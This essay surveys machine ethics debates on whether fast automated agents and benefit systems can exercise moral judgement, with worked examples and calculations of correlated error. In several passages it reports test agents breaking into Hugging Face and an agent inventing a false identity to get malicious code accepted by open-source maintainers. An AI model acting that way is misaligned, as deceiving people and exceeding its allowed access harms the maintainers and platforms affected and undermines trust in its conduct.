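# Fast automated action without moral judgement: is there a gap in machine ethics?

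## The concern, its origin and four things it could mean

Machine ethics is the study of whether machines can behave ethically and how engineers might build them to do so. It concerns the conduct of the machines themselves, not the people who make and use them. PhilPapers' *machine ethics*, an entry in an online index of philosophical work, gives the field the very ambitious final aim of understanding human morality and natural science well enough to engineer a fully autonomous, moral machine.

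In 2026 AI agents brought the field's questions to a much wider public. An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking steps with tools (running code, sending messages, logging in to websites) rather than only answering. Agents take many steps very quickly, and the worry is that nothing in the process checks whether those steps are morally right.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that agents from leading companies "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). His description fits the incident of July 2026 in which agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. According to a November 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and strategy, agents now work too fast for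 humans to understand or judge what they do, so people keep formal responsibility while the practical power to understand and intervene is scattered across models, operators, companies and public authorities. Bengio's concern, by contrast, is about what the agents did, and would still apply if they had acted slowly.

Many commentators see the concern as one about human accountability rather than the morals of machines. Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’* (2026) compares an agent's breach of Australia's Medicare system with the telephone outages at Telstra and Optus that left many Australians unable to reach emergency services. Nobody blamed the computers for the outages. On this view, an agent that breaks into a website is a malfunctioning program, and either the person who typed the prompt or the company that made the program should pay. If nobody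 can tell which, each should be liable for the full loss. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, likewise sees the central threat as a lack of accountability and oversight rather than the technology, as Moyo (2026) reports in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. Genende, in *Why AI Agents Lack Morality Despite Their Complex Behaviour*, uses the ancient Jewish law of the goring ox to argue that the makers are to blame.

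They may well be right about who should pay. That leaves open what the makers got wrong. A company that has paid damages has to change something before it runs the agent again, and the change might be a better grasp of right and wrong in the machine, a slower machine, narrower permissions or a person with a stop button. (Crooked Timber's own remedy is to take away many of the powers that make agents useful, such as logging in with passwords and making payments.)

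### Wiener's argument of 1960

The concern about speed is much older than language models. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics (the science of information feedback systems), began writing about the ethics of automation soon after the Second World War, according to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*. The classic statement of the concern is Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article adapted from a lecture.

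He first rejects the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and therefore stays open to human correction at every moment. His counterexample is a program that learned to play checkers. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, using tactics that could be quite unforeseen.

Machines also act far faster than people do over a limited range of tasks. Wiener grants that we may in principle be able to understand any machine we make, but he denies that we can count on understanding it in the time it takes to act. We may understand what it did only long afterwards, so although machines are "theoretically subject to human criticism", the criticism may come too late to matter. This is the gap between nominal control (a later term), meaning the right to stop or correct a machine, and what Wiener called effective control. For example, a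 driver has the right to brake, but braking won't prevent a crash if he sees the wall too late.

Wiener next points out that human action is feedback action, meaning that we steer by reports of how things are going. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he receives no signal of his body's position. An operator with a hand on the switch has the same problem if she doesn't learn in time that she ought to use it. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

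The owner of the bottle factory is ruined because stock piles up faster than news of it reaches him, which can happen even if nothing in the factory is fast by a computer's standards. Wiener says this kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

He concludes that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the data to intervene before it is complete, we had better be sure beforehand that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really want. He imagines a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game misstate what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

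Wiener's argument applies only to action that is irrevocable as well as fast. It does not cover a quick decision that a clerk can undo the next week without harm to anyone. Wiener also makes no claim here about whether a machine can tell right from wrong, because the moral choice is the choice of purpose, which people make before the machine starts. A reader who accepts every step could conclude that the remedy is better control engineering, or that the machine must make some of the judgements itself because nobody else could do so in time. Wiener saw a difficulty with a machine intelligent enough for that. He compared it to the slaveholder's wish for a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible.

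The point about understanding still applies. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person who gives a task to an agent, which splits the work among thousands of subagents. By the time they finish, no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. In such a case, records may exist but not be usable in time. This failure differs slightly from the ataxia patient's, in which the signal is missing.

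### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

A moral judgement is an assessment that an action is right, wrong or permissible, whether someone reaches it quickly or slowly. Moral deliberation is the process of weighing reasons for and against an action before judging it. A nurse who immediately refuses to falsify a patient's chart has made a moral judgement with hardly any deliberation. People who complain that machines act "without moral judgement" often conflate the two.

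Machines can also be relevant to ethics without doing either. James Moor classified the possibilities in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), and much of the field still uses his classification.

An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, does not reason about whether theft is wrong, but its designers took that into account by making it hand out the right amount, check that the funds are there and, often, limit how much a customer can withdraw in a day.

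An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, decide what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. In Moor's phrase, such a machine would act from ethics, not merely according to it. He had no everyday example, so he used Isaac Asimov's fictional robots and a hypothetical relief robot that decides whom to help first after a hurricane. A *full ethical agent* does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. A normal adult human is the everyday example.

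Moor advised the field to work on explicit ethical agents, because he thought full agency was too ambitious for now and implicit agency not ambitious enough. He did not think all ethical work required consciousness, since a chess program plays well without it by getting the right information and processing it properly. The objection he took most seriously was that computers lacked common sense, on which ethics depends heavily. He also distinguished whether a machine is competent to decide from whether we should let it, two questions that public argument tends to merge. Even if a robot could choose your dinner very well, you might reasonably prefer to choose it yourself.

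Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, disputes the scale, arguing that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all, which would leave only the kind that includes humans. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses how useful the scale is to regulators under the European Union's AI Act. This report uses the scale only to distinguish different things an engineer might have left out. Software that pays benefits is an ethical-impact agent whatever its design, since it moves money to people who need it. With an added rule that blocks duplicate payments, it becomes an implicit ethical agent. Whether it should be more than that depends on what is thought to be missing.

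### Four readings of the gap

Imagine a public agency that hands a million benefit claims to one automated system. The system reads each file, applies the rules, and pays, refuses or suspends. A critic says that it does all this and nothing ever asks whether the decisions are right. She could mean any of four things:

1. The system cannot judge whether a decision is right.
2. The system can judge, but its judgement does not govern what it does.
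3. Neither the system nor any human has time to judge.
4. The wrong shows only in the total, and not in any single decision.

One or more of these could be true of the same system, and fixing one may do nothing for another. For example, hiring more reviewers gives people time to judge but doesn't change whether the machine can judge.

Suppose a claimant's payment stops because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital. If the system cannot judge, no amount of extra time would lead it to treat her suspension as wrong. One possibility is that moral judgement requires something no machine has. Pope Leo XIV appears to hold a view like this. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports him saying in October 2026 that machines "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean". Philosophical argument has to settle that claim, because no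 test score will persuade someone who thinks that judging takes a body and a life. The other possibility is that machines can judge in principle but current ones do it badly. Testers could investigate this by giving the system the hospital case and similar cases that deserve the opposite answer, then checking whether its verdicts follow the difference that matters. Good verdicts would still not prove moral competence, the capacity to produce acceptable outputs for morally relevant reasons.

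Suppose the system runs on a language model. When a tester describes the woman's case to it, it answers that suspending her would be wrong. That night, working through the queue, it suspends her. This reading requires the same system to give a sound verdict and act against it on the same facts, so the evidence has to include the case posed both as a question and as a task. An incident report alone is rarely enough. Mint's *Why guardrails and constitutions aren't enough to stop rogue AI* describes how an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute invented a false identity to persuade the maintainers of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and nobody had forbidden it. The article argues that people would have known better because they absorb unwritten norms over a lifetime and want others to think well of them. These are separate explanations,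 because an agent might deceive when it doesn't know the norms and so cannot judge, or when it can judge but has no motive to act on its judgement, and its behaviour would look the same from outside.

The July incident is weak evidence for knowledge without effect. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* reports that a minority of the agents refused to take part and called the plan "unethical", while others went ahead. But the refusals came from different agents, so they do not show whether any of those that went ahead had first judged the break-in to be wrong.

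The reading about time comes from Wiener. If the system needs one second per claim and takes them in order, it finishes in under twelve days. Caseworkers who spent ten minutes on each file would need close to a hundred working years in total. The human half of this reading holds only if people cannot review decisions before they take effect, and cannot notice and halt a run of bad ones before it does irreparable harm. The woman in hospital lost her flat while the agency was withholding her money, and repaying her would not get the flat back. NDTV Profit's *The Next Big Crisis Will Be Caused By An AI Agent* makes the point briefly: "having the authority to intervene is different from being able to exercise it". Evidence would come from case records that show how long a fault ran before someone stopped it, and from studies of how many errors human reviewers catch.

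The claim that the machine has no time to judge is harder to believe. If the system can judge but needs an extra second per decision, the agency waits twelve days longer. The agency may not want to accept that delay, but then it has chosen the shortage of time. An aircraft's collision warning is different because the situation determines how much time there is. Anyone who says there was no time to judge should therefore explain why the decision could not wait.

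Finally, suppose that an auditor could check any single decision and find nothing wrong with it. The system sends each claim with an unclear address for a further check, which takes three weeks. A fair-minded caseworker would order the same check. Across a million claims, though, the delay falls almost entirely on people who move often because they are poor, and the hostels and food banks in a few towns all come under strain at once.

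On the reading about totals, a set of decisions is bad as a set although each member is defensible. This differs from a single fault that the system repeats. Moor imagined a program with the millennium bug, which misreads every date after 1999. A benefits system with that bug would make thousands of wrong decisions, and one file would be enough to expose it. Repetition would make the error much worse, but each decision would be wrong on its own. Defensible decisions could also add up to a bad result when many systems make them. NDTV Profit describes an imagined crisis that starts with thousands of agents, each doing what its designers intended and interacting in ways nobody foresaw. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay by Bariach with Harry Law (2026), argues that building well-behaved AI one model at a time is not enough, and that safety will depend on the world the agents share. Even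 a million tests that each score one case cannot detect that a set of decisions is bad as a set. An investigator would need records of the whole population, showing who waited, for how long, and where they lived.

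## Philosophical arguments over whether acting rightly requires deliberation

Some philosophers hold that machines cannot judge right from wrong because they lack something every moral judge must have, though these philosophers disagree about what it is. Their opponents point out that people often act well without stopping to think, and that a designer can do a machine's moral thinking in advance.

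Each side tends to pick examples that suit it, so it helps to test every argument on the same two decisions. Suppose the automated benefits system blocks a payment if the same bank account has already received one for the same month. When a man claims twice by pressing the button twice, the system blocks the second payment, as its designers intended. Later, a hostel burns down and its forty residents lose their bank cards and papers. A charity files their claims and asks the agency to pay the money into the charity's own account, with a note on each file explaining why. The system pays one resident and blocks the other thirty-nine payments because they meet the rule's conditions. Nobody at the agency had thought of such a case, but a caseworker who read the notes would see that the rule was never meant for these people.

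### Rules and the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made the best-known case that something is missing in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). Their subject was autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, and they wanted an objection that better technology could never answer. They offered two. One concerns rules, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) reconstructs it in three steps, which come to this:

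1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to an exhaustive list of principles, because programmers build machines out of explicit instructions.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to such a list.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Several prominent philosophers have held views that support step 2. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that human moral judgement uses general principles at all. Even John Stuart Mill, who believed in a single supreme principle, thought no one could frame rules of conduct that needed no exceptions.

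Unlike the double claim, the hostel fire is exactly McDowell's kind of case. Step 2 rules out a complete list for the whole of morality, but a very short list might still be right for a narrow task. So even if the argument is sound, it gives no reason to think the system did anything badly when it blocked the man's second payment.

Step 1 is the weak one. As Philosophical Disquisitions pointed out in 2015, a programmer can have a machine infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases without writing any down. Engineers have since built language models in roughly this way. Purves and colleagues could reply that a trained model still runs on instructions, so its judgement has been "codified" after all. But "codified" would then mean different things in the two steps. Step 2 would need the much larger claim that no computation of any kind could match a moral outlook, whereas McDowell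 argued only that principles stated in words could not capture one. Semler (2025) similarly argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that if codifiability is the problem, the problem lies in how people program machines. We would have to find out by testing whether a trained system would pay the hostel residents.

The other objection is that using a machine to kill would be wrong even if it could one day make moral decisions as good as ours, because anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons, and a machine cannot act for moral reasons at all. In machine ethics terms, the weapon might achieve moral performance (producing morally acceptable outputs) but would lack moral competence. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the objection's conclusion as resting on an unsound argument.

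Purves and colleagues argue that the reasons behind an act matter even when the act is the same. They borrow an example that *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) repeats. Someone who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, while someone who gives her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. Their main example is a sociopathic soldier who fights in a just war and obeys the rules about sparing civilians and limiting force. He takes no pleasure in killing, but he never treats the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to fight, and Purves and colleagues conclude that we should be just as uneasy about sending a machine.

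One reply compares error rates. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a human soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and often misreads the scene, so he picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. A machine that does not act for moral reasons picks one 5% of the time. Over a thousand targets, the soldier makes 200 wrongful attacks and the machine makes 50, and it would be strange to excuse the extra 150 because the soldier meant well. Purves and colleagues accept much of this. They think the lack of right reasons always counts against using such a machine, but that other considerations can outweigh it, so it does not justify an absolute ban. Even if the objection is permanent, whether a particular weapon is acceptable still depends on how many mistakes it makes.

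A second difficulty is that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022), an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, argues that a machine incapable of acting for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On that view, human soldiers would be preferable only if they always acted for the right reasons.

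Dombrovszki disputes the premise about war. Traditional just war theory requires right intention from the politicians and commanders who start and direct a war, and Purves and colleagues extend this requirement to every act of every soldier. Dombrovszki also doubts that their argument can exempt driverless cars, which sometimes have to make lethal choices. Purves and colleagues answer that cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely face such choices. Dombrovszki considers the number of lethal choices the wrong measure, because just war theory permits killing combatants and only the accidental deaths of non-combatants should be compared. Purves and colleagues are in any case prepared to accept that no autonomous system is fit to make morally serious decisions, which could well include decisions to stop someone's income.

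If nothing in the system cared about the man who claimed twice, it is hard to say what he has lost. He got the money he was owed, and the designers had a good reason for blocking the rest, even if the software didn't. The hostel residents have a real complaint, because a person who took their hardship as a reason would have hesitated before applying the rule. The sociopath would have no cause to hesitate, and we don't notice this in the original example only because Purves and colleagues stipulate that he gets every decision right. When the rules don't fit a case, his indifference makes him likely to get it wrong. But that objection is about mistakes, so it would not apply to a machine that made fewer of them. The remaining objection is that it is disrespectful for something indifferent to decide a person's fate. This weighs heavily against killing by machine and only slightly against withholding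 a duplicate payment.

### Reckoning, judgment and feeling

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argues that machines lack judgment because of how they relate to the world. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls what computers do "reckoning", which means calculating over representations, often far better than people can. He uses "judgment" for thought that fits the situation it is about and rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. Judgment in this sense covers more than verdicts of right and wrong. For example, a doctor exercises it when she distrusts a blood test because her patient looks far too well.

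He argues, roughly, that every representation leaves things out. To use one well, you have to be able to tell it apart from the thing it represents, and go by the thing itself when the two differ. Only someone who cares how the world really is will do that. Computers don't care about anything in this way, so he concludes that they reckon but do not judge.

Reckoning is enough for the double claim, because the system treats "same account" as a stand-in for "same person", and in this case that is accurate. Smith accepts using reckoning machines for work like this, but objects to giving them work that needs judgment. In the hostel fire, the shared account belongs to a charity, and the residents go hungry unless somebody or something notices that "same account" does not mean "same person" there.

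An engineer might answer that noticing doesn't require caring, because a program can look for unusual patterns and hold back the claims that fit them. Forty claims on one account are unusual, but fraud looks like that too. To tell a fire from a fraud, the system has to connect the rule with its purpose and read the notes in that light. Perhaps a system to which nothing matters could also do this. If Smith means that it would do so unreliably, he is making a prediction that tests could count against. He may instead mean that such a system would not really be judging even if it got every case right. Tests are irrelevant to that claim, but it also wouldn't matter to the residents who want their money.

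Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that machines lack feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. It screams and pulls its hand off a hot stove but feels no pain. Véliz thinks algorithms are similar to zombies with regard to morality. On this view, understanding what is wrong with inflicting pain requires knowing what pain is like. Beings that feel nothing cannot value anything, so they cannot act for moral reasons. An algorithm's "values" are at most entries on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

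Semler replies by breaking the response to a moral reason into three parts. The agent must notice a morally relevant feature, treat it as counting for or against an action, and be able to change its decision accordingly. Suppose Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slow way that would injure nobody. He has to notice the injury, count it against the quick route, and be disposed to choose differently if the facts were different. None of this seems to require feeling. We often learn that someone is in pain from a third person, and we can know that people want pain to stop and that causing it is bad without feeling any at the time, much as someone can know what sandpaper is without having touched it.

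Véliz requires an agent to "feel the pull" of its reasons. Semler accepts that people often do, but adds that we also make decisions against the pull of our feelings, and sometimes should. Semler concedes that without feelings, people might struggle to recognise a morally significant situation in time to act. The agent Semler defends is an imaginary future robot, so the argument does not show that any existing machine responds to moral reasons.

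The zombie comparison makes it hard to explain bad conduct by a lack of feeling. A zombie duplicate of a good caseworker would pay the hostel residents, because by definition it does whatever the caseworker does. So a lack of conscious experience can't by itself explain why a system blocks them. It may explain why blaming or thanking the system would be absurd, which matters for questions of responsibility. But if actual systems fail in cases like the fire, they fail because there is something they can't do, and Véliz would need to show that only a feeling creature could do it.

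Semler offers a better guide to what that something might be, using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. On this account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can, among other things, follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. An official who understood the double-payment rule in this way could work out for herself why it doesn't apply after the fire. Experience of hardship might help her, but these are all reasoning abilities, and an examiner could test for them.

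### Acting well without deliberating

A moral judge does not seem to need deliberation. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder give a general argument for this in *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012). Deliberating is itself something people do for reasons, such as the importance of a decision. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, you would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to do that, and you could never begin. So we must be able to respond to some reasons without deliberating. Deliberation is a way to improve our response when a question is difficult.

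A nurse who immediately refuses to falsify a chart may act rightly without deliberating. Bernard Williams thought that deliberation could even spoil an act. In his example, a man can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he is moved by the thought that she is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, he has "one thought too many".

Williams was criticizing moral theory that demands an impartial justification for everything, and he was not thinking about machines. Still, his example and the regress argument rebut the common complaint that a decision is defective merely because it took a millisecond and involved no weighing of pros and cons.

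Acting without deliberation does not by itself make a machine like a good person acting from habit. The nurse and the husband don't deliberate, but they still respond to something that matters, and would have acted differently if it had been absent. In the double claim, the designers' rule plays a comparable role, as a sort of habit they formed for the machine. Good human habits also give way when they should. A driver who brakes without thinking at every red light will also slow down without thinking when a ball rolls into the road. The husband has presumably never had to choose between two drowning people before, yet he gets it right at once, so new situations don't always call for deliberation. In the hostel fire, the residents need something in the process to respond to the notes on their files, whether quickly or slowly.

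### Judgement at design time

If acting rightly doesn't require deliberation at the moment of action, perhaps it doesn't require judgement at that moment either. An airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second, too fast for the driver or the device to deliberate, and people don't fault it for lacking moral judgement. Engineers decided years earlier which collisions should trigger it. In Moor's classification, an airbag is an implicit ethical agent because moral considerations are built into its design.

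The same argument applies whenever designers can foresee a decision. They can consider the relevant facts with far more time and advice than anyone on the spot would have, settle what is right and build in the answer. The machine then repeats a judgement that people have already made. The system that blocked the double claim worked this way, and its speed is no objection because people had already taken the time to deliberate.

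Designers can foresee a decision and still judge it badly. American airbags of the early 1990s were powerful enough to restrain an adult man who wasn't wearing a seat belt, and in low-speed crashes some killed children and small adults. Regulators responded by allowing weaker airbags and later by requiring tests with smaller dummies. Moral reasoning inside the airbag would have added nothing, because the poor judgement was made during design and needed to be corrected there.

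In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) base their view of machine ethics on the idea, shared with Smith, that computers have no grasp of what their symbols stand for. A machine learns nothing about real cats from the label "cat" on a picture. Smith warns against giving such machines work that needs judgment, whereas Evans and colleagues conclude that engineers should stop trying to make them reason morally and should limit the harm the machines do. On this deflationary view, machine ethics is a set of constraints that people impose on a machine's behaviour, and the machine itself follows no ethics.

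One illustration is a coffee machine with no coin slot. You stand in front of it and look at it, and an algorithm determines whether you get a cup. After a while people notice that it serves young men and never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex and no opinions about either, but it is plainly discriminating, and its makers ought to have prevented this. So a machine's behaviour can be ethically faulty even if nothing in the machine could have recognised the fault.

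Evans and colleagues then separate two kinds of design work. In ordinary driving, a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once by keeping its distance and slowing down near cyclists, and the ethical questions concern matters such as privacy and honest disclosure by the manufacturer. In other situations the claims conflict, as when a collision is unavoidable or, in the coffee machine example, when a thirsty customer and a person with dangerously low blood sugar both need the last dose of sugar. For these cases, experts decide in advance which facts carry moral weight and which rule should settle the conflict, for instance that a child on foot comes before the comfort or safety of a passenger, and the car then behaves as if it were a moral agent where society expects one.

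This approach differs from building a moral machine, though a sceptic might call it the same thing under another name. The car doesn't work out that children matter more, and if the experts chose the wrong rule, it has no means of detecting the error. So the method covers only the facts the experts listed. The agency's designers had not marked "claimant has lost home and papers" as a fact with moral weight. If they had, the system could have paid the residents.

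van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, object to the moral machine itself. Its advocates say that robots are bound to take a larger part in our lives and must therefore be able to reason morally. They add that such robots would prevent harm, earn public trust, refuse immoral uses, reason better than we do, and teach us about human morality. van Wynsberghe and Robbins find none of these reasons good enough. The appeal to harm is the most important, and the answer to it is that preventing harm is ordinary safety engineering. Chainsaws and lifts can kill people, and their makers deal with this by means of guards and brakes.

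Their point is strongest where a machine does harm because it has its facts wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* recounts how an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The software classified her first as unknown, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and braked too late. A module for weighing human life would not have helped, because the car hadn't recognised her as a human being. In the hostel fire, by contrast, the system had every relevant fact on file but went wrong about which of them mattered. It is fair to call that a safety problem, but the safety feature it needs is some way of telling which facts matter.

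Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019), a group of machine ethicists and commentators, published a joint reply in which they disagree about the reasons on the list but agree that the research is worth doing. They use "artificial moral agent" both for machines designed to work out what is ethical and for machines merely designed to avoid unethical consequences. The airbag fits the second description, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins presumably don't object to building airbags, so part of the disagreement is about what the term means. The rest concerns machines that would reason about moral questions for themselves, and the case for building those has to rest on situations that designers can't settle beforehand.

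Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, answers the objection that designers make all the moral decisions by arguing that they cannot anticipate every move of the systems they build. Chess programs already play far better than the people who write them, and so does AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the much harder game of Go, which beat some of the world's best players. But the comparison with games is limited. AlphaGo's designers didn't foresee its moves, but they fixed the aim and the rules, and no move within the rules of Go can wrong anybody. A benefits system or a care robot, however, can achieve the aim its designers chose in a way they would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

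Misselhorn's example from elderly care is more persuasive. An old man who lives alone hasn't moved for some time, and the question is how long his monitoring system should wait before calling his family. Designers can foresee this question and could set the delay at two hours, but the right delay depends on whether he is ill, whether he likes to sit and read all afternoon, and how much he minds being watched. The designers know which considerations matter, but not how they will combine in his case. Many cases are like this, less settled than the double claim but less unexpected than the fire, and in these a machine that can weigh several considerations has the greatest advantage over one with a fixed rule.

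Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale and Bologna, thinks the danger lies with the people who delegate. In a 2026 interview, TPI's *Qual è la morale dell'Intelligenza artificiale*, he remarks that a dishwasher washes dishes better than he does but doesn't know how to wash. He argues that because we confuse performance with understanding, we try to hand over responsibility along with the task, which we can't do. He says the risk is a person who stops asking where he is going, not a fast car. His example is an algorithm that schedules hospital visits, which may be useful if it saves time but replaces judgement with efficiency if it comes to define a good visit as a short one.

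Floridi's example shows a weakness in relying on judgements made at design time, even for routine decisions. Each appointment may look fine, and the designers may have foreseen every one. Their mistake, or the hospital's, is to stop asking what the visits are for. Someone needs to keep checking whether an answer built into the system five years ago is still right.

He is less convincing on speed. As Wiener saw, whether the person in the car can ask where he is going and act on the answer depends partly on the car's speed. A caseworker who reads the residents' notes on Tuesday is too late if the money would have paid for beds on Monday night. His other worry, that people who delegate moral decisions lose the capacity to be moral subjects, would remain even if the machine decided perfectly, so it doesn't help us decide whether the machine needs to judge.

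A defender of design-time judgement could also reply that the machine needs no moral reasoning if it stops and passes any unfamiliar case to a person. But the system must first recognise that the case is unfamiliar, and its rule treats the hostel fire as thirty-nine more double payments. Designers could add a limit, so that more than ten blocked claims on one account go to a caseworker. That would catch the fire without any moral judgement in the software, but it would miss a smaller fire with six residents. To catch that one too, the designers must either send so many cases to people that little of the automation is left, or give the system some ability to recognise, from a note it has never seen, that a rule has stopped serving its purpose.

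## Calculations of what speed, number and sameness add to harm

A system will make some wrong decisions even if it can recognise when a rule has stopped serving its purpose. How many people those decisions harm depends on factors that have little to do with its judgement, such as how fast it acts and how long it runs before somebody stops it.

### Errors before a halt

The stopping delay is the time between a system's first wrong action and the moment someone halts it. If the system works at a steady pace and gets a steady share of its decisions wrong, multiplication gives the number of errors:

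wrong actions before a halt = action rate × error rate × stopping delay

Suppose a clerk decides 10 cases an hour and gets 2% of them wrong, and her supervisor steps in after 40 working hours. She makes 10 × 0.02 × 40 = 8 errors. A machine decides 1,000,000 cases an hour and gets 0.1% of them wrong, and an engineer switches it off after 45 minutes. It makes 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.75 = 750 errors.

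The machine is twenty times as accurate as the clerk, and people stop it more than fifty times as quickly, yet it makes over ninety times as many errors. To limit it to eight errors, the engineer would have to stop it within 29 seconds. Nobody can read a complaint, find the cause and decide to shut down a public service in that time. This is a numerical example of Wiener's problem of two controllers on different time scales.

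A defender of the machine will reply that the comparison involves unequal amounts of work. Deciding the same 750,000 cases would take 1,875 clerks a full week, and they would make 15,000 errors, or eight each. The machine's record is therefore worse per incident but better per decision, so anyone who wants fewer claimants to suffer seems bound to prefer the machine.

That conclusion is often right, but it depends on somebody having to decide those 750,000 cases anyway. Sometimes they get decided only because the machine is fast. An agency that used to recheck each claimant's income once a year may recheck it every night once this costs almost nothing. Without the machine, most of those decisions and their errors would not happen.

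The reply also assumes that the clerks never learn. Suppose their errors all come from misreading a new regulation, and the supervisor explains it to them at the end of the first week. If 75 clerks work through the 750,000 cases in 25 weeks, they make 600 errors in the first week and none after that, which is fewer than the machine makes. Slow work leaves time to correct the misreading before most cases are decided. If the errors come from tiredness instead, explaining the regulation won't stop them and the total goes back to 15,000. So to tell whether the clerks or the machine would be better, we need to know what causes the errors as well as the error rates.

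An average error rate also doesn't predict how many errors a machine will make when it malfunctions. If a faulty update makes the machine refuse three valid claims in every ten, it makes 225,000 errors in the same 45 minutes. A system that makes only 100 errors a day exceeds the machine's original 750 in just over a week, and some faults last much longer. Knight Capital's trading software malfunctioned for about 45 minutes in 2012, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful welfare debts for years.

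Finally, some errors do more harm than others. If all 750 claimants get their money a day late, they may suffer less than the clerk's eight, two of whom lost their homes. Errors by a machine are also easier to trace. It usually leaves a log that engineers can use to find everyone a fault affected and repay them at once, while finding 15,000 scattered errors by clerks means rereading the files. This advantage of automation applies only to harm that money or an apology can undo.

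### When every decision-maker makes the same mistake

The machine's 750 errors might be unrelated, or they might all be the same mistake, such as misreading double-barrelled surnames. One repair would then fix them all, but until the engineers make it, a claimant with such a name will fail every time she applies, and at every other agency that uses the same software. This is correlated error, where the same mistake recurs in many decisions because one system, or copies of it, makes them all.

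To see what correlation adds, imagine ten employers who each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. A thousand qualified people apply to all ten. Every employer wrongly rejects 100 of them, so there are 1,000 wrongful rejections in total, whatever software the employers use. The distribution is what differs:

| Wrongful rejections per applicant | Ten independent screens | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
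| None | 349 people | 900 people |
| One | 387 people | 0 |
| Two | 194 people | 0 |
| Three to nine | 70 people | 0 |
| All ten | almost certainly 0 | 100 people |

The chance that all ten employers reject a given qualified person is one in ten billion if their errors are independent and one in ten if they share a model. Most applicants fare better under the shared model, since 900 of them are never wrongly rejected. But people generally need only one job, and under independent screening almost everyone gets past at least one employer. An auditor checking any single employer would find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

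Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term outcome homogenization in *Picking on the Same Person* for this pattern, in which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A result of 1 means that such people are no more common than chance would predict. For the ten employers that use the same model, the result is a billion.

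They also tested whether systems have to be identical for this to happen. Using German loan data and US census data, they trained some models on the same records and others on separate random samples from the same source. The models that shared records generally failed the same people more often, though not in every test. Their error rates were nearly the same as those of the other models. In the census data, the effect was clear for individuals but almost absent for racial groups, so an audit that only compared groups would miss it. Building on a shared pretrained model had mixed effects. In a test on photographs of faces, models trained from scratch failed more uniformly than models with a common base, the reverse of what the researchers expected.

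*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later provided evidence from actual hiring, using records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and then recommends whom to consider. Among people who applied for ten positions, the company's models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance predicts. The researchers estimate that ten applications would bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1% if the decisions were independent, but that it takes 25 under these models.

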